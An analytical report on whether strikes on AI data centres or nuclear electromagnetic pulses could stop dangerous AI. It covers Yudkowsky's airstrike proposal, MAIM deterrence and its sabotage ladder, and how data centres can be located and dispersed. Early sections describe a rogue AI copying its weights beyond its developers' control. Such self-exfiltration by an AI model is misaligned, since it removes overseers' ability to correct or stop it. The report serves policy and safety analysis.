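# Destroying data centres and using electromagnetic pulses against dangerous AI: feasibility and humanitarian cost

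## What is proposed, and against which threats

The most capable AI systems depend on a fairly small number of very large data centres. Since 2023 some writers on the dangers of AI have argued that states should be ready to destroy such a data centre, or its power supply, if nothing else will stop a project that might kill everyone. Others have asked whether a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which sends a powerful electromagnetic pulse to the ground, could disable an AI that had already escaped human control. Most of these writers fear superintelligence, a form of AI that does not yet exist and would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether either measure could work depends first on what the data centres contain and what a developer can remove from them.

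### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building or campus of networked computers with its own power supply and cooling. The largest ones for AI hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games but also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI. People in the field call the computing capacity these chips provide "compute". A current high-end chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so a hundred thousand of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting other equipment. That is about what 80,000 American homes use on average, and the largest sites draw several times as much.

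The electricity usually comes from the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, though some sites also burn gas in their own turbines. Batteries and diesel generators cover interruptions. Nearly all the power becomes heat, which pumps and chillers remove. In the newest halls, they do this by piping liquid right past the chips. Fast cables connect the chips so that thousands of them can work on a single calculation.

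That calculation is the training run. An AI model is a very long list of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions or more. Training starts with random numbers. The computers feed the model a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted what came next, calculate the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and make those changes. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. Each chip usually processes part of a batch, and the chips have to combine their results before the next batch starts, so developers want as many chips as possible close together on a fast network. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but this slows training and takes more engineering work.

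Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A current chip has about 100 to 300 gigabytes of fast memory, so ten or twenty chips can hold and run the whole model. Serving millions of customers still takes an enormous number of chips, but each copy of the model runs independently, and the copies can be in different countries.

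A model's weights can survive the destruction of the data centre that produced them. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive and can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Developers also save snapshots of the weights throughout a training run, because some hardware is always failing in a large cluster, and they can keep those snapshots at another site. An attack that levels a data centre therefore destroys chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, and interrupts whatever they were doing, but the model, the code and the people who know how to train it again may survive.

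### Three threats, and what each would require an attacker to destroy

Writers who discuss attacks on data centres have different emergencies in mind. In one scenario, the major powers have agreed to ban large training runs, and one country starts to assemble a big cluster of chips anyway. The dangerous model does not exist yet, so the enforcers need to remove the capacity to train it, which sits in one place or a few. If the agreement also controls the sale of chips, the offender cannot easily buy replacements, and one strike may set it back for a long time. This case is the most favourable to an attack because governments have already done the hard political work of reaching an agreement.

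A rival state that is close to superintelligence is a harder target. No ban exists, so nobody controls the rival's chip supply. The rival already has working models, experienced staff and, if it is prudent, copies of its weights in several places. An attacker would have to destroy enough compute to stall the whole project, and the rival would probably rebuild. The attack would gain time, and fear of another one may also change the rival's plans. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence between states, relies on that fear.

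Another threat is an AI that has copied itself beyond its developer's reach. The research organisation RAND uses the term rogue AI for a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Once such a system has spread, destroying the original data centre would achieve little, because stopping the AI would mean eliminating every copy, and each copy is a file that can run on a few servers anywhere. If nobody knows where the copies are, the remaining option is to deny the AI the use of computers in general, by cutting power and communications or damaging electronics across whole regions. RAND has examined the nuclear pulse for this case. Such a measure works by disrupting everyone's electricity and communications, which would be a side effect in an attack on a single site.

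An airstrike that would end a half-built training project would do nothing about model weights stored on servers in six countries. One case can also turn into another. A cluster that violates a ban is a fixed target during the training run, but once somebody copies a good enough snapshot of the model out of the building, the enforcers must also deal with the copied weights, and a late strike may achieve very little.

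### Yudkowsky's proposal of March 2023

The proposal that started the public argument concerned what to do if someone breached an agreed ban. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer who has worked on the subject since 2001 and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, as he explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023. He expected the first superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth if it was built under anything like present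 conditions, and he thought that learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more.

He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a system and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. Immediate multinational agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. Enforcement would get harder as the cap fell, because ever smaller clusters would become violations and inspectors would have more places to watch.

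This list ends with the use of force. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of one to reduce the risk from large training runs.

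Many readers took that last passage as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in an addendum of 31 March. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear exchange he had in mind was that the other side would start one. He added that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He called the strike pre-emptive, but the usual term would be preventive, because a pre-emptive strike responds to an imminent attack, and a data centre under construction is a threat that may arise later.

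In the same addendum, Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that announced it would strike a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. Critics could have made more of this concession. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

### Force by states and violence by individuals

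Yudkowsky has also responded to the charge that his argument licenses private violence. In the addendum of 30 March 2023, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that an honest advocate of a treaty should admit this, but that a police officer enforcing a law is doing something different from a man who shoots a city councillor over a zoning rule.

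After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he returned to the subject at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He defended state force because people can predict and avoid it, since it comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn. Private violence, he argued, adds an unknown number of further dangers to everyone's life.

Yudkowsky also argued that attacks would be ineffective. A company would replace an executive who tried to stop its research, and if one researcher did not find the missing piece, another would a few months later. If one company went under, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the main supplier, already sells everything it can make. He therefore thinks that closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay the final death toll without reducing it. A truck bomb would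 hit one data centre while all the others kept running. He added that such attacks lose a movement public sympathy, and observed that some supporters of faster AI development were openly taunting his side to commit them.

This reasoning applies to governments too. If destroying one data centre changes nothing while the rest of the industry continues, doing it with an air force changes little more. Yudkowsky's case for strikes therefore depends on the worldwide ban. Without it, the work moves to wherever it is still legal. He used Iceland as his example of a country whose data centres could endanger everyone if they were the only lawful ones left.

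### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

Almost at once, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented the article as a demand that states threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that would not stop their AI research. Yudkowsky denied this, and his wording supports him, although his sentence ranking the danger of AI above that of a full nuclear exchange was likely to be read that way.

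The rest of the objection still applies despite the denial. Vice argued that an American airstrike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one on a data centre in Texas, would start a war between two nuclear powers whatever kind of bomb the attacker used. A full nuclear exchange could kill billions through the explosions and the famine that followed. The magazine added that, unlike nuclear weapons, the AI in question is hypothetical.

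Yudkowsky argues that the risk of war is worth running. He wrote in 2023 that if the United States, Britain and China came to believe that a large GPU cluster might annihilate their own populations, they would not let Russia build one, even if they were certain that Russia would answer a strike with nuclear weapons. He thinks the worst thing they could do is be vague, because Russia might assume that they would back down, and they might attack anyway. He wants them to announce well in advance what they believe and what they will do.

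The disagreement is over a few quantities that nobody can measure. Let *d* be the amount by which a strike lowers the probability of human extinction, and *w* the probability that it sets off a nuclear war. By a simple expected-harm calculation, the strike is justified only if *d* times the harm of extinction exceeds *w* times the harm of nuclear war. Someone who is nearly certain that the cluster will kill everyone, and that the strike will prevent it, puts *d* close to 1 and can accept a large *w*. If *d* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.2, the strike is justified only if nuclear war is less than a quarter as bad as extinction. Some people believe it is, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. However dangerous the AI is, *d* is smaller if the strike only delays the project or if someone elsewhere finishes the same work.

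The threat might also fail to persuade anyone. A nuclear-armed government that does not share the fear of AI will probably see an ultimatum as blackmail, and may reason that giving in once invites further demands. It could harden or hide its data centres, or speed up the project. If most great powers were frightened enough to risk nuclear war, they would also be willing to try sanctions and a cut-off of chips, which are much less dangerous. Yudkowsky wants diplomacy to come first, and argues that if a government still refuses, clear warnings make a miscalculation less likely. This is plausible, but a warning helps only if the other side believes it.

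### The 2025 book and the position of governments

By 2024 the worldwide shutdown had become the declared aim of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* set the objective of convincing major powers to end the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They kept the treaty and the monitoring of chips, and added a ban on research that makes training more efficient. The ban would reduce the need to keep lowering the ceiling on computing power, but it would require policing what scientists publish. They still propose military strikes as a last resort, even against a state that threatens nuclear retaliation.

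*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, states the book's position on force most plainly. It says that if a state is determined to press ahead despite international pressure, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required." It accepts limited military action, and even war if the offending state chose to escalate, but calls for every effort to announce the policy beforehand so that nobody has to carry it out. It expects such cases to be rare, because a government that understood the danger would want the ban for its own safety, and one that did not would still hesitate to defy a coalition of, for instance, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

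That coalition includes Russia, which was Yudkowsky's example in 2023 of a country that refuses to join. His 2026 essay instead uses North Korea, which steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He proposes that the United States and China tell North Korea to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with its roughly fifty nuclear bombs, but he would go ahead despite that possibility. The new example is much easier for his argument because it sets a small, isolated state against nearly everyone else. It does little to address the case of a hostile great power.

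The supplement adds the American strike of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear programme to the precedent of Osirak. Both attacks show that states sometimes bomb a facility to stop a weapon that does not yet exist. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so these precedents are also limited evidence about the scenario that alarmed Yudkowsky's critics.

The position also rests on the premise that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. In December 2025, a reviewer of the book in Lawfare judged that premise unproven, arguing that it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who is unsure about those questions can still favour a treaty, but it is much harder for them to favour an airstrike on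 a nuclear power.

No government is known to have adopted such a policy as of October 2026. Yudkowsky's own organisation drafted the treaty he described in his 2026 essay. He also mentioned a proposed national ban on new data centres. Its sponsors had added limits on GPU exports after he pointed out that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from abroad. The Decoder reported that he told the New York Times he would count the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty. He had already written in the March 2023 addendum that he did not expect governments to take up his proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

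## The case for deterring rivals by threatening their data centres

The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would enforce a ban that most great powers had already accepted. No such ban exists, and governments might take longer to negotiate one than companies take to build the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a form of restraint that would not require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They argued that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could deter every state from trying. They named the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War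 condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. They recommend that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and agree on rules that make it less dangerous. A government could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for example by protecting its data centres and threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks them.

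### Why a rival's superintelligence would alarm other states

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if one state approached superintelligence, other states would see a threat to their survival whether or not it kept control of the system. If it kept control, it might use the system to invent weapons that end the nuclear balance, such as a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike or sensors that find every submarine. If it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone, including that state's allies.

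Their argument relies heavily on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if all this labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. In a shorter TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask readers to consider how the United States would react if China were about to pull ahead.

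Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they put China only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. They add that China could probably steal an American model's weights, and that nuclear powers could protect their forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one, and that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Those plans are weak evidence that a recursion will happen, but better evidence that a cautious government will have to consider it, which matters because deterrence depends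 on what the government believes.

The paper also offers two historical parallels. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the states with the most reason to stop the Soviet Union and China chose to accept the large arsenals that both went on to build.

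### The escalation ladder

The next premise is that a large AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide, and it depends on specialised suppliers and on staff whom a foreign service could recruit or blackmail. Hendrycks and colleagues think that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would be slow and extremely expensive. From this they infer that any state making a bid for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They call such acts "maiming attacks" and arrange them on an escalation ladder:

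1. Espionage against a developer's staff, communications and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights, degrading training runs and making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Kinetic strikes on data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, with attacks on many data centres at once or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

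The proposal would therefore resort to bombing later than Yudkowsky's would. According to the proposal, some leaders may contemplate striking data centres, but "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary", and states should develop better cyberattacks to avoid them. The milder steps still depend partly on the threat of harsher ones, because a developer who can repair the damage and continue has little reason to stop unless something worse may follow.

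Stealing model weights is an odd step on the ladder because it does nothing to stop the project. It narrows the gap between the two states, which helps if the thief mainly fears being dominated. If the thief mainly fears loss of control over the AI, the theft makes matters worse, since two governments now have the dangerous model.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* has since set out a longer list, which includes the assassination of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and, at the top, high-altitude nuclear explosions whose pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the measures near the top, but the list shows that a policy that begins with spying has no natural stopping point short of nuclear war.

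### Measures to limit the harm

Much of the paper's advice is about keeping an attack from killing people or starting a war. It recommends placing large AI data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers placed missile silos far from big cities, so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders. Delaney recommends the same to anyone who favours MAIM, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, which would also lower the risk of escalation.

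Remote siting would protect the people who live near a data centre, but it does less for those who depend on it. A hospital or a payment company may run its software on computers hundreds of miles away. The fourth rung of the ladder also includes power plants. An attack on a plant that serves only the data centre may have few side effects, but the loss of a plant on the public grid could affect homes and water pumps in a city that the planners had meant to spare. Remoteness also makes an attack more tempting, since a leader who would never bomb a suburb might agree to bomb a building in the desert. This is partly intended, because it makes the threat more credible.

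Further measures would help attackers choose the right target and avoid most others. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they can distinguish a rival's destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military deployments. They also suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI would inspect a site's code and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits. This would protect commercial and military secrets. Without such a check, the distinction is unreliable, because a company can use many of the same chips to serve customers one month and train a new model the next.

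The least intuitive recommendation is that states agree not to harden their data centres. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, a state that left its AI projects exposed would reassure its rivals that they could still stop it.

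Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, observe that deterrence would require security strong enough to keep powerful models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage AI development. Companies probably could not reach that range on purpose, or stay in it as attackers' tools improved.

### Red lines and visibility

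Deterrence usually requires the other side to know what it must not do. Under mutual assured destruction, the forbidden act is a nuclear attack, which is sudden and unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent, because a developer can progress in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. They ask which step China would refuse to tolerate.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at a recursion in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation without human direction. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold lies. Laws also constrain people with words such as "reasonable" that have no exact definition. If all other communication fails, a state can use an early, mild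 act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

This reply works better for threats against sudden acts than for threats against gradual ones. A cyberattack that cut off the power would be obvious, even though nobody knows how large an attack would provoke the United States. A foreign government, judging from outside, would find it harder to tell when the automation of research had started. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects the help AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, without a moment at which a rival could say that the forbidden activity had begun. He adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training run.

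Spies may therefore find the building and still misread what is happening in it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the online magazine that Hendrycks edits, made this the central objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney add that large data centres are needed today, but that technical advances might one day let developers spread the work over many computers or conceal it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers. In their view, poor visibility would push frightened states towards early or mistaken attacks even without MAIM, and inspections would reduce the danger. The problem does exist without their proposal, but they present MAIM as a source of stability, so they still need to explain how states would see well enough for it to work.

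They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it can detect only after inspections have begun. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to the dangerous project, but that would be blackmail, which other states would have every reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a milder solution, in which deterrence relies first on ordinary espionage and later on verification. This could work if the espionage is good, and they believe it would be because they consider security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". The plan therefore depends on security staying lax until inspections begin.

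### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the United States could deter them from sabotaging its AI projects. They also note that governments regard training an AI as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Leaders would reverse that judgement only if they were very sure of the danger, which they might never be.

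Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the original aggression and sabotage as self-defence, though it is not clear that international law would support this claim. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because under MAIM a state disables a rival's project before suffering an attack instead of hitting back after one. The fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They instead compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which again concerns a state without nuclear weapons.

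Both sides cite the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that it would deter China from sabotaging an American AI project, while Hendrycks and Khoja take it as proof that vague threats can deter. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, their argument also weakens the case for their own escalation ladder, because the American threat could deter its third rung, overt cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. Covert sabotage avoids this problem, but it is also the easiest kind for a developer to mistake for an ordinary technical fault, in which case it would not serve as a warning.

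### When a threatened state gives way

Even a credible threat may fail to change a rival's mind. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary of 13 March 2025, that a state that halts its AI programme suffers essentially the same loss as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged. If halting is as bad for the state as being sabotaged, it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

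Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Rivals could also aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe any state would continue if it faced the full response they describe.

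An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. For a state considering a race, the present balance of power is worth 0 and winning is worth 100. Halting the whole programme is worth −20, as is losing it to sabotage. Sabotage has a 90% chance of working, and if it fails, the state wins.

| Invented case | Value of holding back | Value of racing on | The state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
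| Sabotage costs only the programme | −20 | 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8 | races on |
| Sabotage brings a further loss of 30 | −20 | 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100 = −35 | gives way |
| The same further loss, but sabotage works only 60% of the time | −20 | 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 100 = +10 | races on |
| The rival demands an end to automated research only | −5 | 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8 | gives way |
| The same demand, but the rival may cheat | −14.5 | −8 | races on |

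The first row is the case that Rehman and colleagues had in mind, in which racing beats halting as long as sabotage has any chance of failing. More generally, let *p* be the probability that sabotage works, *G* the gain from winning, *L* the cost of halting and *x* the further loss that successful sabotage brings. If losing the programme costs the same as halting it, the state halts only when *p* × *x* exceeds (1 − *p*) × (*G* + *L*). With these numbers, *x* must be more than 13 if sabotage works 90% of the time, but more than 80 if it works 60% of the time. Less reliable sabotage therefore needs a much harsher punishment behind it. Abecassis likewise argues that if states cannot count on stopping the project, they will have to threaten things outside it, which makes MAIM far more dangerous.

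The fourth row supports Hendrycks and Khoja. If the state can keep its ordinary AI industry and has to give up only fully automated research, it loses 5 by holding back. It would still lose the whole programme to sabotage, so it holds back without any further punishment. This is probably the best part of their reply. But the margin is thin, because the state races again if the probability of successful sabotage drops below 87.5%.

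The last row adds a 10% chance that the rival secretly continues and comes to dominate the state that held back, which counts as a loss of 100. It assumes that racing would avoid this danger. Even a modest fear of cheating is then enough to undo the bargain, so a threat works much better alongside a way to check that both sides are complying.

All five rows are based on the assumption that the winner can control the AI it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) They present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.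 They reject those scores because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. In the invented example, a 10% chance that victory ends in a disaster worth −1,000 would reduce the value of winning from 100 to −10. A state that would lose only 5 by holding back would then do so without any threat. Convincing a government that it might lose control of its own AI could therefore do more to stop it racing than the ability to bomb its data centres.

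### Too late, or only for a while

A threat against a recursion works only if rivals have time to act once one begins. MIRI's Abecassis says the start of a recursion is about the latest point at which they could react, and warns that the process could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. If it were faster, they would use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line. Delaney also finds months to years plausible. He notes that the recursion must be slow enough for China to detect and fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead, because without the prospect of such a lead nobody would have a reason to attack.

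Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers monitor training runs closely and can go back to an earlier snapshot. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a reduced pace. He has not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and a game's outcome depends on what its designers believe. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept some of this, because they want MAIM to last only for some years, until states have something more verifiable.

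His own solution is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are far easier to see and interrupt. But a line drawn there would prevent advanced AI, along with some of its benefits, so the demand would resemble Yudkowsky's moratorium with two superpowers as the enforcers. In the example above, this makes detection easier but increases what a state gives up by holding back.

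### Whether the United States and China could deny each other AI

Delaney, who had been sceptical alongside Wildeford, later broke the prediction into steps and estimated the probability of each. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months at about 60%. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 25% that all three steps happen.

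His estimates also imply, though he does not say so, that in about 17% of cases China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. That is part of the 42% chance he gives to effective Chinese sabotage, and it is two-thirds as likely as the outcome in which MAIM works. It need not lead to war, since the Americans might rebuild, but it accounts for most of the danger. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and nobody can test them yet. Barnett and Scher compare possible futures without using numbers and reach a similar view, rating the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage.

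China would also have a harder physical task than the United States, because it would have to destroy much more compute, and do so across an ocean. Chinese developers still use many foreign-designed chips, some of them smuggled, so an attack on the supply chain behind American AI would damage China's as well. The United States would face the same nuclear risk as China. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests that Russia may have the strongest motive to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI and might turn to preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them.

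Whoever attacks, a government that has lost several data centres can order the surviving chips into a single national project, pay for replacements and move the work under military protection. To stop such a state from building superintelligence, rather than just delay it, the attacker would have to keep destroying new sites as they opened, which would mean fighting a long war instead of giving a warning. An early attack would do the most lasting damage, because fewer chips would be in place, but at that stage leaders would have the least evidence that the danger was real.

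Some analysts at RAND draw the opposite conclusion about vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less and the United States would not have to disrupt its own progress. Karl Mueller also co-wrote the commentary of March 2025, as did Michael Mazarr. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours a mixture of restraint, mutual assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience would make a panicked first strike less attractive, but it would also remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. A rival that feared American superintelligence would then have fewer ways to stop it and perhaps less time to try.

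## How long destroying data centres would delay an AI project

A threat to destroy data centres gives a state little leverage if its rival can replace them quickly. The delay depends on how much of the rival's compute an attacker can reach and how fast the rival can get new chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates both using chip sales, building permits and satellite images.

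### How concentrated AI compute is

Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world total at 17.1 million, while Epoch AI counted 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15%, but it covered only a sample of large clusters, so the two figures do not show that China's share has fallen. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, but this is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

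Epoch AI found that ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centres. Their computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The computers at the largest site can draw 1.246 gigawatts. In March 2026 the largest site at the time had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, only 3.4% of all those sold by the end of 2025. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the world total, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much bigger than the current largest until the second half of 2027.

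### Size, heat and visibility

An attacker would have little trouble finding the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes how a civilian group finds them. Researchers identify candidates from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then study each site using permits, company disclosures, satellite images and sometimes thermal images. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment they can see. They think their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that this work had located about 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they have presumably found more.

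Cooling equipment is conspicuous because it has to remove so much heat. Pumps must move about 24 tonnes of water every second to carry away one gigawatt of heat if the water warms by ten degrees Celsius. The heat then has to go into the air, a river or the sea, and the fans or cooling towers that release it cover a large area.

Construction also takes long enough to give warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach a gigawatt of total power. This warning is of limited use to an attacker, because an unfinished building contains few chips and the owner can send the ones it has ordered elsewhere.

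A government that gathers its AI industry in one place makes it easier to attack. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture such a programme as a compound in the American desert, full of requisitioned chips and "easily observed by satellite". Today's AI industry is concentrated, but much less so.

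### Spare sites, dispersal and hardening

A developer that loses a data centre may be able to move to another. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that companies were building data centres at 831 sites at the end of September 2025, with a combined capacity of more than 23 gigawatts, about three quarters of it in the United States. Only some of these buildings would suit a large AI project. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that the newest AI hardware needs liquid cooling and a great deal of power, which older data centres may be unable to provide without major upgrades.

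New projects are also spreading to more countries. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power planned for newly proposed large sites fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. A state trying to destroy an American company's compute might therefore also have to bomb sites in Europe or the Middle East, which would bring more governments into the conflict.

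Dispersal helps a training run only if the separate sites can work together. For a model of a trillion weights, sending the full two terabytes of changes between two sites over a 100-gigabit link takes 160 seconds. If the sites do this after every training step, the chips will spend most of their time waiting. The developer can lay much faster links or make the sites communicate less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the second approach in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips trained its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups pooled their changes. Eight groups matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate, the 160-second transfer would average about a third of a second per step.

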